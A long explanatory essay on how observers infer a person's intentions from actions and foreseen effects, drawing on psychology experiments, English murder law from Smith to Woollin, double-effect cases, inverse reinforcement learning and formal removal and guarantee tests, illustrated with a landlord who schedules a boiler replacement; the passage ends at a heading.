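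In a third study, some participants judged whether 12 sentences described intentional or unintentional acts, while others judged whether they were pleasant or unpleasant. Those judging intention remembered more of the unintentional sentences. Rosset inferred that they had worked harder on those sentences because they first had to overrule an assumption that the act was deliberate.

The finding about time pressure is shaky. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) reports a study in which hurrying people made no difference, and they were faster and more consistent when judging acts to be unintentional. Grammar may also matter, since in later experiments haste made people more likely to see the subject of a sentence as acting intentionally but less likely to see its object that way. "He set the house on fire" already presents the man as doing something, so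 a more neutral description, such as "His cigarette fell on the sofa", is safer.

### From foresight to intent in English murder law

In England, murder requires an intent to kill or to cause really serious injury. Judges have therefore had to tell juries what they may conclude about intent from a defendant's foresight, and these instructions have changed several times.

| Authority | What it allowed a jury to conclude |
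|---|---|
| The traditional presumption | A person intends the natural and probable consequences of his acts, unless the evidence suggests otherwise |
| *DPP v Smith* (1960) | He intends them if a reasonable person would have foreseen them, whatever he foresaw himself |
| Criminal Justice Act 1967, section 8 | The fact that a result was natural and probable is only part of the evidence that he foresaw or intended it |
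| *Hyam* (1974) | If he foresaw that death or serious injury was likely, that is enough for murder |
| *Moloney* (1985) | Foresight of a probable result is not intention, only evidence of it |
| *Nedrick* (1986) | The jury may infer intention if he realised that death or serious injury was virtually certain |
| *Woollin* (1998) | The rule in *Nedrick* stands, but the jury "find" intention instead of "inferring" it |

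The traditional presumption combined two inferences. Because the result was obvious, the defendant must have foreseen it, and because he foresaw it, he must have intended it. Duff thinks the first inference makes some common sense. An obvious result is one any normal person would foresee, so we can assume the defendant foresaw it too unless, for example, he was distracted or in a panic. The second inference needed little argument as long as judges counted foreseeing a probable result as intending it.

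Smith drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman was thrown off and died. Under the House of Lords' test, it didn't matter whether Smith had realised what might happen. Ashton reports the objection that the test blurred the line between murder and manslaughter, because it brought gross negligence too close to intention. After section 8, courts again had to ask what the defendant had actually foreseen.

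It didn't settle how much foresight was enough. In the case of Mrs Hyam, who had set fire to Mrs Booth's house to frighten her, Lord Diplock saw no relevant difference between a person who wants to cause harm and one who knows that harm is likely, since both are willing to cause it. Lord Hailsham replied that it would be absurd to say that a surgeon intends to kill a patient just because she knows the operation will very probably do so. Duff adds the example of a reckless driver who knows that he might well kill someone, and who may be a murderer on Lord Diplock's view if he does.

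Moloney and his stepfather had a drunken contest to see who could load a shotgun faster. Moloney won, pulled the trigger and killed his stepfather, but said he never imagined that he might hurt anyone. The case therefore depended on whether he had foreseen any injury at all. Lord Bridge nevertheless gave general advice that juries should ask whether death was a "natural consequence" of the act and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. By "natural" he meant little short of inevitable, but a jury wouldn't know that.

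A judge soon followed this advice at the trial of Hancock and Shankland, two striking miners who had pushed concrete off a bridge above a car taking another miner to work. The concrete killed the driver. The miners said they had meant it to land in a different lane and frighten the men. In 1986 the House of Lords ruled that Lord Bridge's phrase was inadequate, and that a jury must understand how far the inference of intent depends on the probability the defendant foresaw.

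Nedrick's case was very like Mrs Hyam's. He set fire to the house of a woman he had a grudge against, to frighten her, and one of her children died. The Court of Appeal held that foreseeing a highly probable injury was not enough. Under the rule that came out of the case, death or serious injury must have been a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant must have appreciated this. It is therefore not enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen the result, or that the defendant mistakenly believed someone was sure to die.

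### Whether virtual certainty is evidence or a kind of intention

A jury that moves from virtual certainty to intention may be inferring a further fact or only applying a definition. Lord Bridge's judgment in *Moloney* supports both readings. He insisted that foresight was a matter of evidence, but he also imagined a man who escapes his pursuers by boarding a plane that he knows is going to Manchester, the last place he wants to be. Lord Bridge thought that this man clearly intends to go to Manchester, because he is certain to arrive there.

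The strongest argument for a definition is Lord Hailsham's example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo. The passengers' deaths are neither his end nor his means, but few people would accept that as a defence to murder. It is also hard to say what else the jury could be looking for. The judges said that intention was different from both desire and foresight but, as Duff complains, never made clear what it was.

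Some commentators therefore proposed that a person intends whatever he desires or foresees as certain. The draft criminal code of 1989 included a similar definition, and Lord Lane, who gave the judgment in *Nedrick*, later said that the code made clear what his court had failed to explain.

Duff's answer follows from his view that we intend only what forms part of our reason for acting. If the man on the run took the first available plane, he did not intend to go to Manchester, since his escape would have succeeded as well if the plane had landed at Luton. Duff also gives the example of someone who crosses a snow-covered lawn knowing that this will mark the snow, though people rarely cross a lawn for that reason.

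Duff's view also explains why the inference from foresight works in some cases and not in others. The prosecution in *Hancock and Shankland* used the elimination method, and Lord Scarman summed up its argument as a question: what else could a person who threw such objects have intended? If Moloney had known that the gun was pointing at his stepfather from six feet away, it would be hard to think of another reason for pulling the trigger. But the insurance money fully explains why the man bombs the aircraft, however certain he was that the passengers would die.

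So if he is a murderer, it is because knowingly causing certain death is bad enough to count as murder, not because his knowledge shows he was trying to kill. Judges could say this openly. Instead they leave the matter unclear, because they tell jurors when they may not find intention but don't tell them that they must find it when both conditions are met.

A definition would also need care. If the bomb has only an even chance of going off, the deaths are not virtually certain, although they are certain if the plan succeeds. Ashton describes a 1993 Law Commission proposal that deals with this because its test is based on what the person knew would happen if he achieved his purpose. Another of Ashton's examples is a father who throws his child out of a burning house to save its life, knowing the fall will cause terrible injuries. A simple rule about certainty would count him as intending the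 injuries.

As Ashton points out, a court that relies on foresight of certainty doesn't need to identify what the defendant was trying to achieve. A historian should therefore be careful about inferring a killer's aim from a murder conviction, which may show only that the killer foresaw the death.

### Evidence that the agent knew

The judge at Mrs Hyam's trial told the jury that there was unfortunately no meter for measuring a person's intention. Juries have to rely on what defendants did, what they said and the circumstances. Duff thinks it is a mistake to picture the mind as hidden behind behaviour in this way, and points out that even a confession would then be only sounds to interpret. Whatever the right theory of the mind, some kinds of evidence about foresight are much better than others.

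A warning is very good evidence of foresight if the agent read it. The unread literature in the doctor's office shows only what he could have known. A reply to the manufacturer or a note in the margin would be evidence that he had read it and knew. The warning's content matters too. In the Duluth case, the city's Disaster Preparedness Commission had written a memorandum explaining how ice or debris under the bridge could cause a flood, and recommending that the city consider a winter operator. The memorandum shows that the city knew about the danger, but it also covered car accidents and boat collisions, and the city could have known a flood was possible and still thought it very unlikely.

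Past experience can help show how likely the agent thought something was. In ten years, Duluth's current dock inspector had never known a boat to break loose in winter. A retired inspector claimed that it had happened four or five times in forty years, though he couldn't recall any particular occasion. The city's expectations would depend partly on which inspector it had heard from. Likewise, if a tenant had moved out after the heating failed for a week two winters earlier, the landlord would have had good reason to expect the same again. The episode would be much weaker evidence of what the landlord expected if it had happened under the previous owner.

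Preparations are often more revealing than either, because people don't usually prepare for things that haven't occurred to them. If the landlord asked a letting agent in December what those two flats would fetch, he had probably thought that they might become vacant. If he asks about every flat each December, the enquiry isn't evidence of that. Offering to lend the tenants electric heaters would show that he expected them to be cold, but not that he expected them to leave.

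Without such evidence, we have to rely on how obvious the effect was. The more obvious it was, the harder it is to believe an agent who denies foreseeing it. But it has to have been obvious to someone in the agent's position and condition, which in Moloney's case means someone who was drunk.

The date of the evidence matters. Suppose one of the landlord's tenants wrote to say that she would leave if the heating went off. If he received her letter before he booked the fitters, her leaving could have been one of his reasons for choosing January. If he received it after booking but while he could still cancel, her leaving could at most have been a reason for going ahead. If he received it after the fitters had taken the old boiler apart, it came too late to influence his decision.

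## Discarding effects the agent did not want

By this stage the observer has a list of effects that the landlord expected and could have avoided by choosing differently. The observer then uses the elimination method to strike out the ones that look nothing like aims.

Observers usually discard an effect because it left the agent worse off, because people in general avoid it, or because they know that this agent dislikes it. They discard the extra £3,000 for labour because it left the landlord poorer, and the cold flats because hardly anyone wants other people to be cold. If the landlord has complained for years about how much he hates finding new tenants, his friends will want to discard the two departures as well, even though many landlords would be glad of them.

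Evidence about the particular person is usually more useful than a generalisation about people, provided it dates from before anyone accused him of anything. Even a cost, which may seem the safest effect to discard, can be something the agent wanted, because the money normally goes to someone else. If the fitters' firm belongs to the landlord's daughter, the £3,000 may be the reason he chose January.

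### Assumed desirability

Jones and Davis made the generalisation about people part of correspondent inference theory. The *assumed desirability* of an effect is how much the observer thinks people in general would want it. The observer treats a desirable effect as a likely aim, but if most people would avoid the effect, the observer assumes the agent probably didn't want it and put up with it for the sake of something else.

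If an agent accepted effects it didn't want, it must have thought that what it did want was worth them. Suppose a woman moves to a rainier town, where she has a lower salary and a longer commute, and the town's only attraction is its choir. She didn't want the rain, the pay cut or the commute, but her willingness to accept them shows how much she wanted to sing.

So an unwanted effect is still useful evidence after the observer has ruled it out as the agent's aim. If the two new rents together brought in only £40 a month more, the landlord would have needed over four years to recover the £2,000 he lost by choosing January, and the neighbour's theory would look weak.

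### Mikhail's presumption of good intentions

The legal scholar John Mikhail proposed a more specific rule, that when an action has one morally good effect and one morally bad one, observers take the good effect as the aim and the bad one as a side effect unless they learn otherwise. He compared this to the presumption of innocence.

In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) tested the idea by having adults read about a runaway train heading for five people. A man throws a switch that sends the train down a side track, where it kills one person instead. Some readers were told nothing about his aim, some that he wanted to save the five, and some that he wanted to kill the one. All then had to choose one of those two aims as his reason for throwing the switch.

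A man who wanted people dead could have stood still and let the train kill five, so throwing the switch was already some evidence of good intentions. So the researchers ran a second experiment with the numbers reversed, in which he saved one person and killed five. In a third, children aged three to six heard about a girl who puts up a gate to keep a squirrel away from five children's cookies, so the squirrel eats another child's cookie instead. The researchers asked them whether the girl had made that child sad on purpose.

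The table gives the number of people who chose the good effect as the aim or, for the children, who said that the harm was not on purpose:

| Story | Told nothing about the aim | Told the aim was good | Told the aim was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: saves five, kills one | 59 of 60 | 53 of 54 | 18 of 55 |
| Adults: saves one, kills five | 54 of 57 | 50 of 51 | 10 of 57 |
| Children: saves five cookies, loses one | 33 of 50 | 28 of 47 | 5 of 36 |

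Adults who knew nothing about the man's aim answered almost exactly like those who had read that it was good. Only 17 of the 57 who read that he killed five thought it permissible to throw the switch, so the adults weren't simply approving of him. The children's answers follow the same pattern much less clearly. A third of those who had heard nothing about the girl's aim thought she had upset the other child on purpose.

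The adults could choose only between saving and killing as the man's intention, and the story gave him no reason to want anybody dead. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with the second experiment. When a man diverted a trolley from one stranger towards two, their participants inferred that he intended to kill the two. When the one was his brother, they inferred that he was putting his family first and did not intend the deaths. Perhaps people presume good intentions only when the good effect seems enough to explain the action, and Levine's readers chose "to save the one" because the other answer was worse.

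The presumption is probably right most of the time, since most people have ordinary aims. It is least reliable when the agent expected to have to explain himself. For example, a landlord who wants his tenants out has a good reason to choose a method that also gives them a new boiler, because he can then claim that the boiler was his aim.

### Unwanted effects that are means

The cold may have been a means that the landlord disliked, as the deaths were for the terror bomber. An observer who discards the cold because nobody would want it removes the step that connects the boiler to the departures, which then look like luck.

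An observer may have to separate the parts of a single harm to tell which of them the agent intended. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues discuss a version of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main one, so a diverted trolley will still reach the five people unless it hits a man standing on the loop and stops. Someone who diverts the trolley to save the five needs it to hit the man but does not need him to die, because the trolley would stop even if he survived. On Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' analysis, the agent intends the collision but not the death, although he presumably wants neither.

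An observer should therefore keep an effect on the list if the agent could have expected it to lead to anything he might have wanted. The easiest way to check is to start from the last effect in each chain and work backwards. The landlord might well want higher rents, so they stay on the list, along with the departures that made them possible and the cold that may have caused the departures. The observer can discard the labour costs, unless the fitters are the landlord's relatives and he might have wanted them to have the money.

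This rule removes far fewer effects than people expect, but removing more would be worse because the observer might delete a means, which a later test could not then identify. That test can still remove any side effects left on the list.

### Unusual desires

Some people want outcomes that most people avoid. A protester who blocks a road may hope to be arrested because a trial would bring publicity, and a martyr may welcome death. Someone with nowhere to sleep may break a shop window to spend the night in a police cell. An observer who assumes that nobody wants to be arrested will look for another aim and probably settle on a wrong one, such as theft.

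A spiteful agent wants to harm someone else for its own sake. In an experiment published in 2001 by the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald, most subjects gave up some of their own money to destroy other people's. A laboratory game with small sums probably makes people look more spiteful than they are in everyday life, but the result suggests that spite is too common to ignore. If the landlord had a grudge against his tenants, he might have wanted them to be cold and been willing to pay the £3,000 for it.

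The same act can also come from an unusually good motive or an unusually bad one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagine someone who diverts a trolley away from two strangers and towards her own brother. She may believe that all lives count equally, or she may have wanted her brother dead. Few people want a sibling dead, so the second explanation has a low prior probability, but an observer should still consider it.

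### Assuming desires in order to infer them

To discard an effect, the observer relies on beliefs about what the landlord wants, which is what the observer is trying to find out. The landlord's friends say he is too kind ever to want his tenants gone, and as evidence they mention that he once let a tenant pay the rent late. But he may have done that because evicting her would have cost more than waiting.

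This circularity is less serious when some of a person's actions are easier to interpret than others. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sommerville and Crane showed 10-month-old infants an adult pulling a cloth with a toy on it. Infants can take either the cloth or the toy to be the goal, but those who had seen the same adult reach straight for the toy tended to think the adult was pulling the cloth to get the toy. Similarly, if the landlord had offered his two tenants a discount to renew their leases in December, it would be hard to believe that he wanted them out in January.

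Mathematical work on the problem shows that no amount of watching the landlord is enough to work out his desires without assuming something about them.

### Why behaviour fits many goals

In computer science, working out goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the behaviour.

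*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. The set is large, and it includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. If the landlord cares about nothing, January is as good a choice for him as June.

Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, but it also favours explaining a landlord's choice of January by a strong preference rather than a slight one, and many real choices are close.

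Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences as they were. A more troublesome kind concerns means and ends. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if a reward function *r* fits the behaviour, so does every function of this form:

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* Σ *h*(*s*′) *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − *h*(*s*)

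Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is the action, and *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next. *β* is the weight the agent gives to the next period's rewards compared with this period's, and *h* can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. The new function adds a reward when the agent enters a situation and takes it back in the following period. These changes cancel out, so the best course of action stays the same.

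Suppose one landlord cares only about rent. Another also cares about rent, but gets £500 worth of pleasure whenever a flat empties and £500 worth of annoyance when he lets it again. As long as both relet their empty flats straight away, they will make the same decisions, so nobody could tell from those decisions that the second landlord likes to see tenants go. If the council began to requisition empty flats, the second landlord would have a reason to drive tenants out that the first would not.

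### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the person's goals into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

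All of these landlords, for example, do exactly the same things:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| The tenants to leave | He picks the action that best achieves his goal |
| The tenants to stay | He picks the action that worst achieves his goal |
| Nothing | He would act this way whatever he wanted |
| At each moment, to do exactly what he does then | He follows his strongest immediate desire |

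Scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the same facts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the landlord who wants his tenants to stay and gets everything backwards is about as simple as the one who wants them out, though most people would call the first explanation the simplest. A programmer could turn either description into the other by adding two minus signs.

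They argue that the last two explanations in the table are simpler than any realistic account of a person, because those explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account would also have to specify the person's mistakes in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. An accurate planner would have to include the size of that effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

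Watching the landlord in more situations won't necessarily help, because a man who gets everything backwards might do so in all of them. Asking him may not help either, because his answers are also behaviour and he might get those backwards too.

One objection is that this argument would apply to physics too. Physicists explain the history of the universe with a set of laws and a starting state. Someone could instead propose a single law that produces the whole history without a starting state. The shortest program for this law would be hardly any longer, since it could do the physicists' calculation internally. Yet physicists manage to separate laws from starting states, and few people think simplicity is useless to them.

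The objection weakens the claim that realistic accounts are more complicated, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture and support mainly with informal arguments. If a person's goals and habits are the shortest way to generate their behaviour, a description of the behaviour can't be much shorter than a description of the goals and habits. But the objection doesn't affect the argument about the minus signs. Simplicity still gives at most a slight reason to prefer the competent landlord to the backwards one, and observing more of his behaviour won't necessarily strengthen that reason.

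Armstrong and Mindermann think people interpret each other using shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. We can accept this without worrying much about the backwards landlord, because nobody would seriously propose him.

Milder versions of the same trade-off are common, though. The neighbour assumes the landlord plans carefully and concludes that he wanted the tenants out, while the landlord's friends think he is disorganised and conclude that he didn't. They are partly disagreeing about his competence, so it might help to find out how he organised his other repairs.

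### When goals can be identified

Rawat and Rust survey the assumptions that economists and computer scientists have used to get round these problems. One is that the value of a particular action is known. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for instance, researchers assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero to the reader, and used that to work out the value of reading on. In the landlord's case, we can similarly assume that he would rather have £2,000 than not, which gives us a minimum value for his aim.

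If the assumption is wrong, the inferred goals will be wrong too, even when they fit the behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust point out that we can always fit a person's choices by assuming they value each action according to how often they choose it.

Another approach is to observe the same agent in different environments. If actions have sufficiently different consequences in two environments, the agent's behaviour in both can identify its rewards, except for a constant added to all of them. Watching experts who plan over different lengths of time can also help. These results assume that the agent chooses well by its own standards, and usually that we know what it believes.

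Observers who know an agent's goal can also use its choices to infer its beliefs. In tennis, a server evidently wants to win the game, so researchers could treat that goal as known and infer from where professionals chose to serve what they believed about their chances. The researchers couldn't have inferred both the goal and the beliefs from the same choices without further assumptions.

More recent results are also mixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning how to get what it wants. If we know only that its mistakes become negligible on average over time, we can in general infer its favourite action in each situation but nothing about how it ranks the others. We can infer more if we make stronger assumptions about how it makes mistakes. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether a person's biases can be identified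 from behaviour at all, and proposes changing the person's rewards to find out.

These methods can still be very useful. Researchers at Google inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million trips and, according to Rawat and Rust, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But recommending a route doesn't require knowing whether drivers avoid hills because they dislike them or because hills use more fuel, while investigating an aim often does require that sort of distinction.

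### Knobe's chairman

In the train experiments, people treated the harm as a side effect. Joshua Knobe's best-known experiment, published in 2003, seems at first to show the opposite. He asked people in a Manhattan park about a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment.

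Of the people who heard this story, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Others heard a version in which the programme helped the environment, and only 23% of them said that he helped it intentionally. Many Labs 2, a large international project that repeated 28 psychological studies, reported in 2018 that it had replicated the result, with a difference of 1.75 standard deviations between the two versions, compared with 1.45 in the original study.

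This doesn't contradict Mikhail's presumption, because readers of the train story had to work out what the man was trying to do, whereas the chairman says he is after profit. When researchers asked whether it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment, far fewer people said yes. Most people seem to understand that the harm was a side effect, even though they call it intentional.

Knobe's explanation is that moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. His critics suggested instead that people are keen to blame the chairman, and either let this distort their judgement or avoid saying "not intentionally" because it would sound like an excuse. In a later story of Knobe's, a chairman in Nazi Germany, again interested only in profit, makes a change that happens to break a racial identification law. About 80% of people said that he broke the law intentionally.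 When the change instead happened to comply with the law, only about 30% said that he obeyed it intentionally. Few people can have wanted to blame him for breaking such a law, so the critics' explanations fit this case poorly.

In-Mind's *CEO's, morality, and minds* argues that people's judgments of intention depend on whether an effect is good or bad in general, rather than on whether it is moral. The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed that people count an effect as intentional when they see it as a cost the agent accepted in return for a benefit. In his story, a man who wants the largest smoothie learns either that it comes in a commemorative cup or that it now costs a dollar more, and says he doesn't care. About 95% of people said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, and 45% said he got the cup intentionally. But paying the dollar is a means of getting the smoothie, so we would expect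 people to call it intentional even if costs had no special status.

Another suggestion resembles Jones and Davis's point about undesirable effects. Knowingly breaking a rule reveals more about someone than following one, because a person who follows a rule may not have thought about it, while a person who knowingly breaks one must have been willing to. This explanation fits the Nazi story as well as the original one. It is less clear why this difference should matter when the chairman has already said in both versions that he doesn't care.

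None of these explanations gives us a reason to think the chairman was trying to harm the environment. If a former tenant says the landlord drove her out intentionally, she may mean only that he knew she would leave and didn't care. It would be better to ask her what she thinks he was trying to achieve, and why she thinks so.

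## Asking whether the agent would have acted without the effect

After the first three steps, the landlord's list still includes the higher rents, the two departures, the cold flats, the grant and a boiler that won't break down in midwinter. Some of these may not have influenced his choice. The grant, for example, would have pleased him even if he hadn't considered it when he booked the fitters.

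The fourth step is therefore to ask how his decision depended on each effect.

### Duff's test of failure

Duff suggests asking whether the agent would have considered the action a failure without the effect. Suppose a lecturer gives Pat a fail grade and she turns out not to mind. If the lecturer then thinks the grade didn't achieve its purpose, hurting her was at least part of the aim. If the lecturer thinks it did, because the essay got the mark it deserved, hurting her was not part of the aim.

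An agent can be disappointed by an outcome without having failed at what they intended. The lecturer wanted Pat to be upset and will be disappointed if Pat isn't, whether or not that was the purpose of the grade, so an observer can't tell from the disappointment what the grade was for.

The test gives sensible answers in some difficult criminal cases. Duff describes Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free some friends and killed twelve people living nearby. The bomb would still have done what he wanted if nobody had died, so he did not intend the deaths, even if he was sure they would happen. Duff would still hold him fully responsible for them. In the *Gillick* case, the House of Lords considered a doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a girl of fifteen, knowing that this will make it easier for someone to have sex with her illegally. The doctor wants to protect the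 girl's health, and the prescription would not have failed if she never had sex, so the doctor does not intend to make the crime easier.

The test seems to give the wrong answer when the effect is a means to the agent's end. Someone writes to Pat pretending to be a poor widow, and Pat sees through the lie but sends money anyway. The letter succeeded without deceiving her, so the test seems to imply that the writer never intended to deceive her. Duff answers that we must apply the test to what the writer believed when sending the letter. The writer thought Pat wouldn't pay unless she believed the story, and so expected the plan to fail without the deception. Similarly, a landlord who thought that only the cold would make his tenants leave intended the cold, even if they would have left when asked.

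The test is based on two conditions for acting because of a desired result. First, the agent would not have acted unless it wanted the result and believed that the action might produce it. Second, if another action had seemed a much more efficient way to get the result, the agent would have done that instead.

Both conditions have apparent exceptions. A man returns a lost wallet for the reward, but would have returned it without one because he is honest. A gunman who doesn't want to be caught fires at Pat from 200 yards, although he would be more likely to hit her from closer. Duff replies that we have described their aims incompletely. The first man wants to get the reward or return the wallet, and the gunman wants to kill Pat without being caught.

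The efficiency condition is useful to an observer. If the landlord wanted his two tenants out, he could perhaps have paid them £500 each to leave, which would have cost less than the £2,000 he lost by choosing January. If he knew they would have accepted, the neighbour has to explain why the landlord didn't offer.

### Bratman's three roles

Another approach is to look at what an intention does between the decision and the act. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that the terror bomber's intention to kill the children in the school plays three roles in his thinking, and that the other pilot's expectation of the same deaths plays none of them.

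Because the terror bomber intends to kill the children, he has to find out when they will be in the school and which bombs would destroy it. The pilot attacking the munitions plant doesn't need to think about how to kill them.

Intending an effect also rules out plans that would prevent it. Suppose each pilot considers sending troops into a nearby area, and realises that the enemy would respond by evacuating the children. The terror bomber has to give up this idea or change his plan for the raid. The other pilot can go ahead, since an evacuation wouldn't protect the plant.

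Finally, the intention guides what he does. If the children move to another building, the terror bomber will change his target.

Bratman stipulates that both missions weaken the enemy equally. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes him explaining that his main interest is the psychology of the two pilots rather than the moral principle.

The three roles suggest where to look for evidence. If the landlord was trying to get his tenants out, he may have wondered how many cold weeks that would take. He would have had a reason to refuse if the fitters offered to lend the tenants heaters, and to try something else if the tenants were still there in February. If he was only afraid of a breakdown, he would have had no objection to the heaters.

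But some intentions need hardly any planning. A landlord who is confident that three weeks of cold will be enough can book the fitters and wait, and his correspondence will look innocent. He might also refuse the heaters because he would have to pay for the electricity. Evidence of the three roles therefore supports a suspicion of intent more strongly than the lack of such evidence counts against it.

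### The removal test and the guarantee test

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues turned the question of whether the agent would still have acted into a procedure, the *removal test*. They draw the decision as a diagram, with arrows running from the agent's choices to their effects and from the effects to whatever the agent values. They work out the agent's best plan, delete one or more effects, and work out the best plan again. The agent intended the deleted effects if deleting them changes the best plan and deleting only some of them would not.

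Suppose a man diverts a trolley from five people towards one. If we delete the one person's death from the diagram, diverting the trolley is still his best plan, so he did not intend the death. He did intend to save the five, because without that effect he would have no reason to touch the switch.

The test covers whole plans as well as single acts. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagine a trolley heading for one person. One switch would send it towards five people, but a second switch further along would then send it down an empty track. The best plan is to throw both switches, and an agent following that plan intends to save all six people, even though throwing the first switch looks like sacrificing five to save one when considered alone.

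Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later described their own definition in similar terms. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his action made no difference to whether it occurred. The action could make no difference either because the outcome would never happen or because it would happen anyway. Their formal definition assumes that the outcome would happen anyway.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this with the *guarantee test*. Under this test, an agent intended an effect if guaranteeing that effect under another option would make that option just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if Alice's car were going to be destroyed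 anyway.

In symbols, let *V*(*a*) be the value the agent expects from the chosen option *a*. Let *V*(*a*′ + *E*) be the value of another option *a*′ if the effects *E* were certain to follow from it as they would from *a*. The agent intended *E* if, for some *a*′,

*V*(*a*′ + *E*) ≥ *V*(*a*)

and no smaller set of effects would be enough.

Ward and colleagues also correct a mistake in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition, which says that an agent intends the best outcome it thinks possible. They imagine a program that recommends videos and earns points when somebody watches them. It earns the most when the viewer falls asleep and leaves the video running, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, the program would intend only that outcome. The guarantee test excludes it, because the viewer would have fallen asleep whatever the program recommended.

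### Two landlords who act alike

To see how the tests work, suppose there are two landlords with identical blocks of flats. Rowe wants the higher rents and values reletting the two flats at £5,000. He puts no value on avoiding a midwinter breakdown. Bell values avoiding a breakdown at £5,000 and puts no value on reletting. Waiting until June is worth £0 to both. In January, each gets the £1,000 grant and pays £3,000 extra for labour. January is therefore worth the same to both men:

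5,000 + 1,000 − 3,000 = £3,000

Both landlords choose January. Suppose also that the tenants leave only because of the cold, that the landlords can relet only if the tenants leave, and that neither landlord cares about the cold or the departures for their own sake.

For the removal test, we take away one effect of January, along with anything that depends on it, and see whether January is still worth more than £0. For the guarantee test, we add the effect to June and see whether June is now worth at least £3,000.

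| Effect | Rowe: January without it | Rowe: June with it | Bell: January without it | Bell: June with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He relets two flats for more | −£2,000 | £5,000 | £3,000 | £0 |
| Two tenants leave | −£2,000 | £5,000 | £3,000 | £0 |
| Three weeks in cold flats | −£2,000 | £5,000 | £3,000 | £0 |
| No midwinter breakdown | £3,000 | £0 | −£2,000 | £5,000 |
| £1,000 grant | £2,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 |
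| £3,000 of extra labour costs | £6,000 | −£3,000 | £6,000 | −£3,000 |

Both tests show that Rowe intends the cold. If his tenants had stayed warm, they would not have left, and he would have lost £2,000 by choosing January. If they were somehow going to be cold for three weeks in June too, they would leave then, and June would be worth £5,000 to him. He intends the cold and the departures as means, and the reletting as his end. Bell intends only to avoid a breakdown.

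The grant is a welcome by-product for both. Without it, each would still have chosen January and made £2,000. Neither would have waited until June just because the grant would still be available.

The tests agree here because the values are additive. If January is worth *N* more than June, and an effect is worth *v*, the removal test counts the effect as intended when *v* is greater than *N*, and the guarantee test does so when *v* is at least *N*. The tests differ only when *v* equals *N*.

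The answer therefore also depends on how close the decision was. If the extra labour had cost £5,500, January would have been worth only £500. Without the grant, both landlords would have waited until June, so both would intend to get it. Their desire for money would be the same as before, but the grant would have changed their decision.

An observer can't fill in this table by watching the two men, but we can use its figures to decide what to ask. For instance, we can ask what each man would have done if his tenants had given notice in December. Rowe would have had no reason to pay for a January job, while Bell would have gone ahead.

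### Agents with several reasons

Asking about one effect at a time can give the wrong answer when the agent has more than one reason to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. He wants them both dead, and either death would be enough reason for him to do it. If the bomb weren't going to kill Rufus, he would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Asking about each death separately would therefore suggest that he intended neither.

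Both tests avoid this by using the smallest set of effects whose removal would change the decision. Removing both deaths would make the bomb pointless, but removing only one would not, so the smallest set contains both and he intends both.

Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill. No single benefit would be enough to make her donate. As a side effect, she starts receiving the charity's newsletter. Suppose she values each benefit at £80, gives £100 and doesn't care about the newsletter. Donating is then worth £140 to her. If she could have one benefit without donating, she would gain only £80, so she would still donate. If she could have two, she would gain £160, so she wouldn't donate. Two benefits are therefore the fewest that would stop her donating if she could have them anyway. Each benefit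 belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend the newsletter, because adding it to a pair makes no difference to her choice.

When an action has just two benefits and one drawback, this means that the agent intends a benefit if it would have justified the action on its own, or if the agent would not have acted without it. The landlords' £1,000 grant meets neither condition. An honest man's £50 reward for returning a wallet might meet the first, if he would have made the journey for £50 alone.

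### How the lists affect the answer

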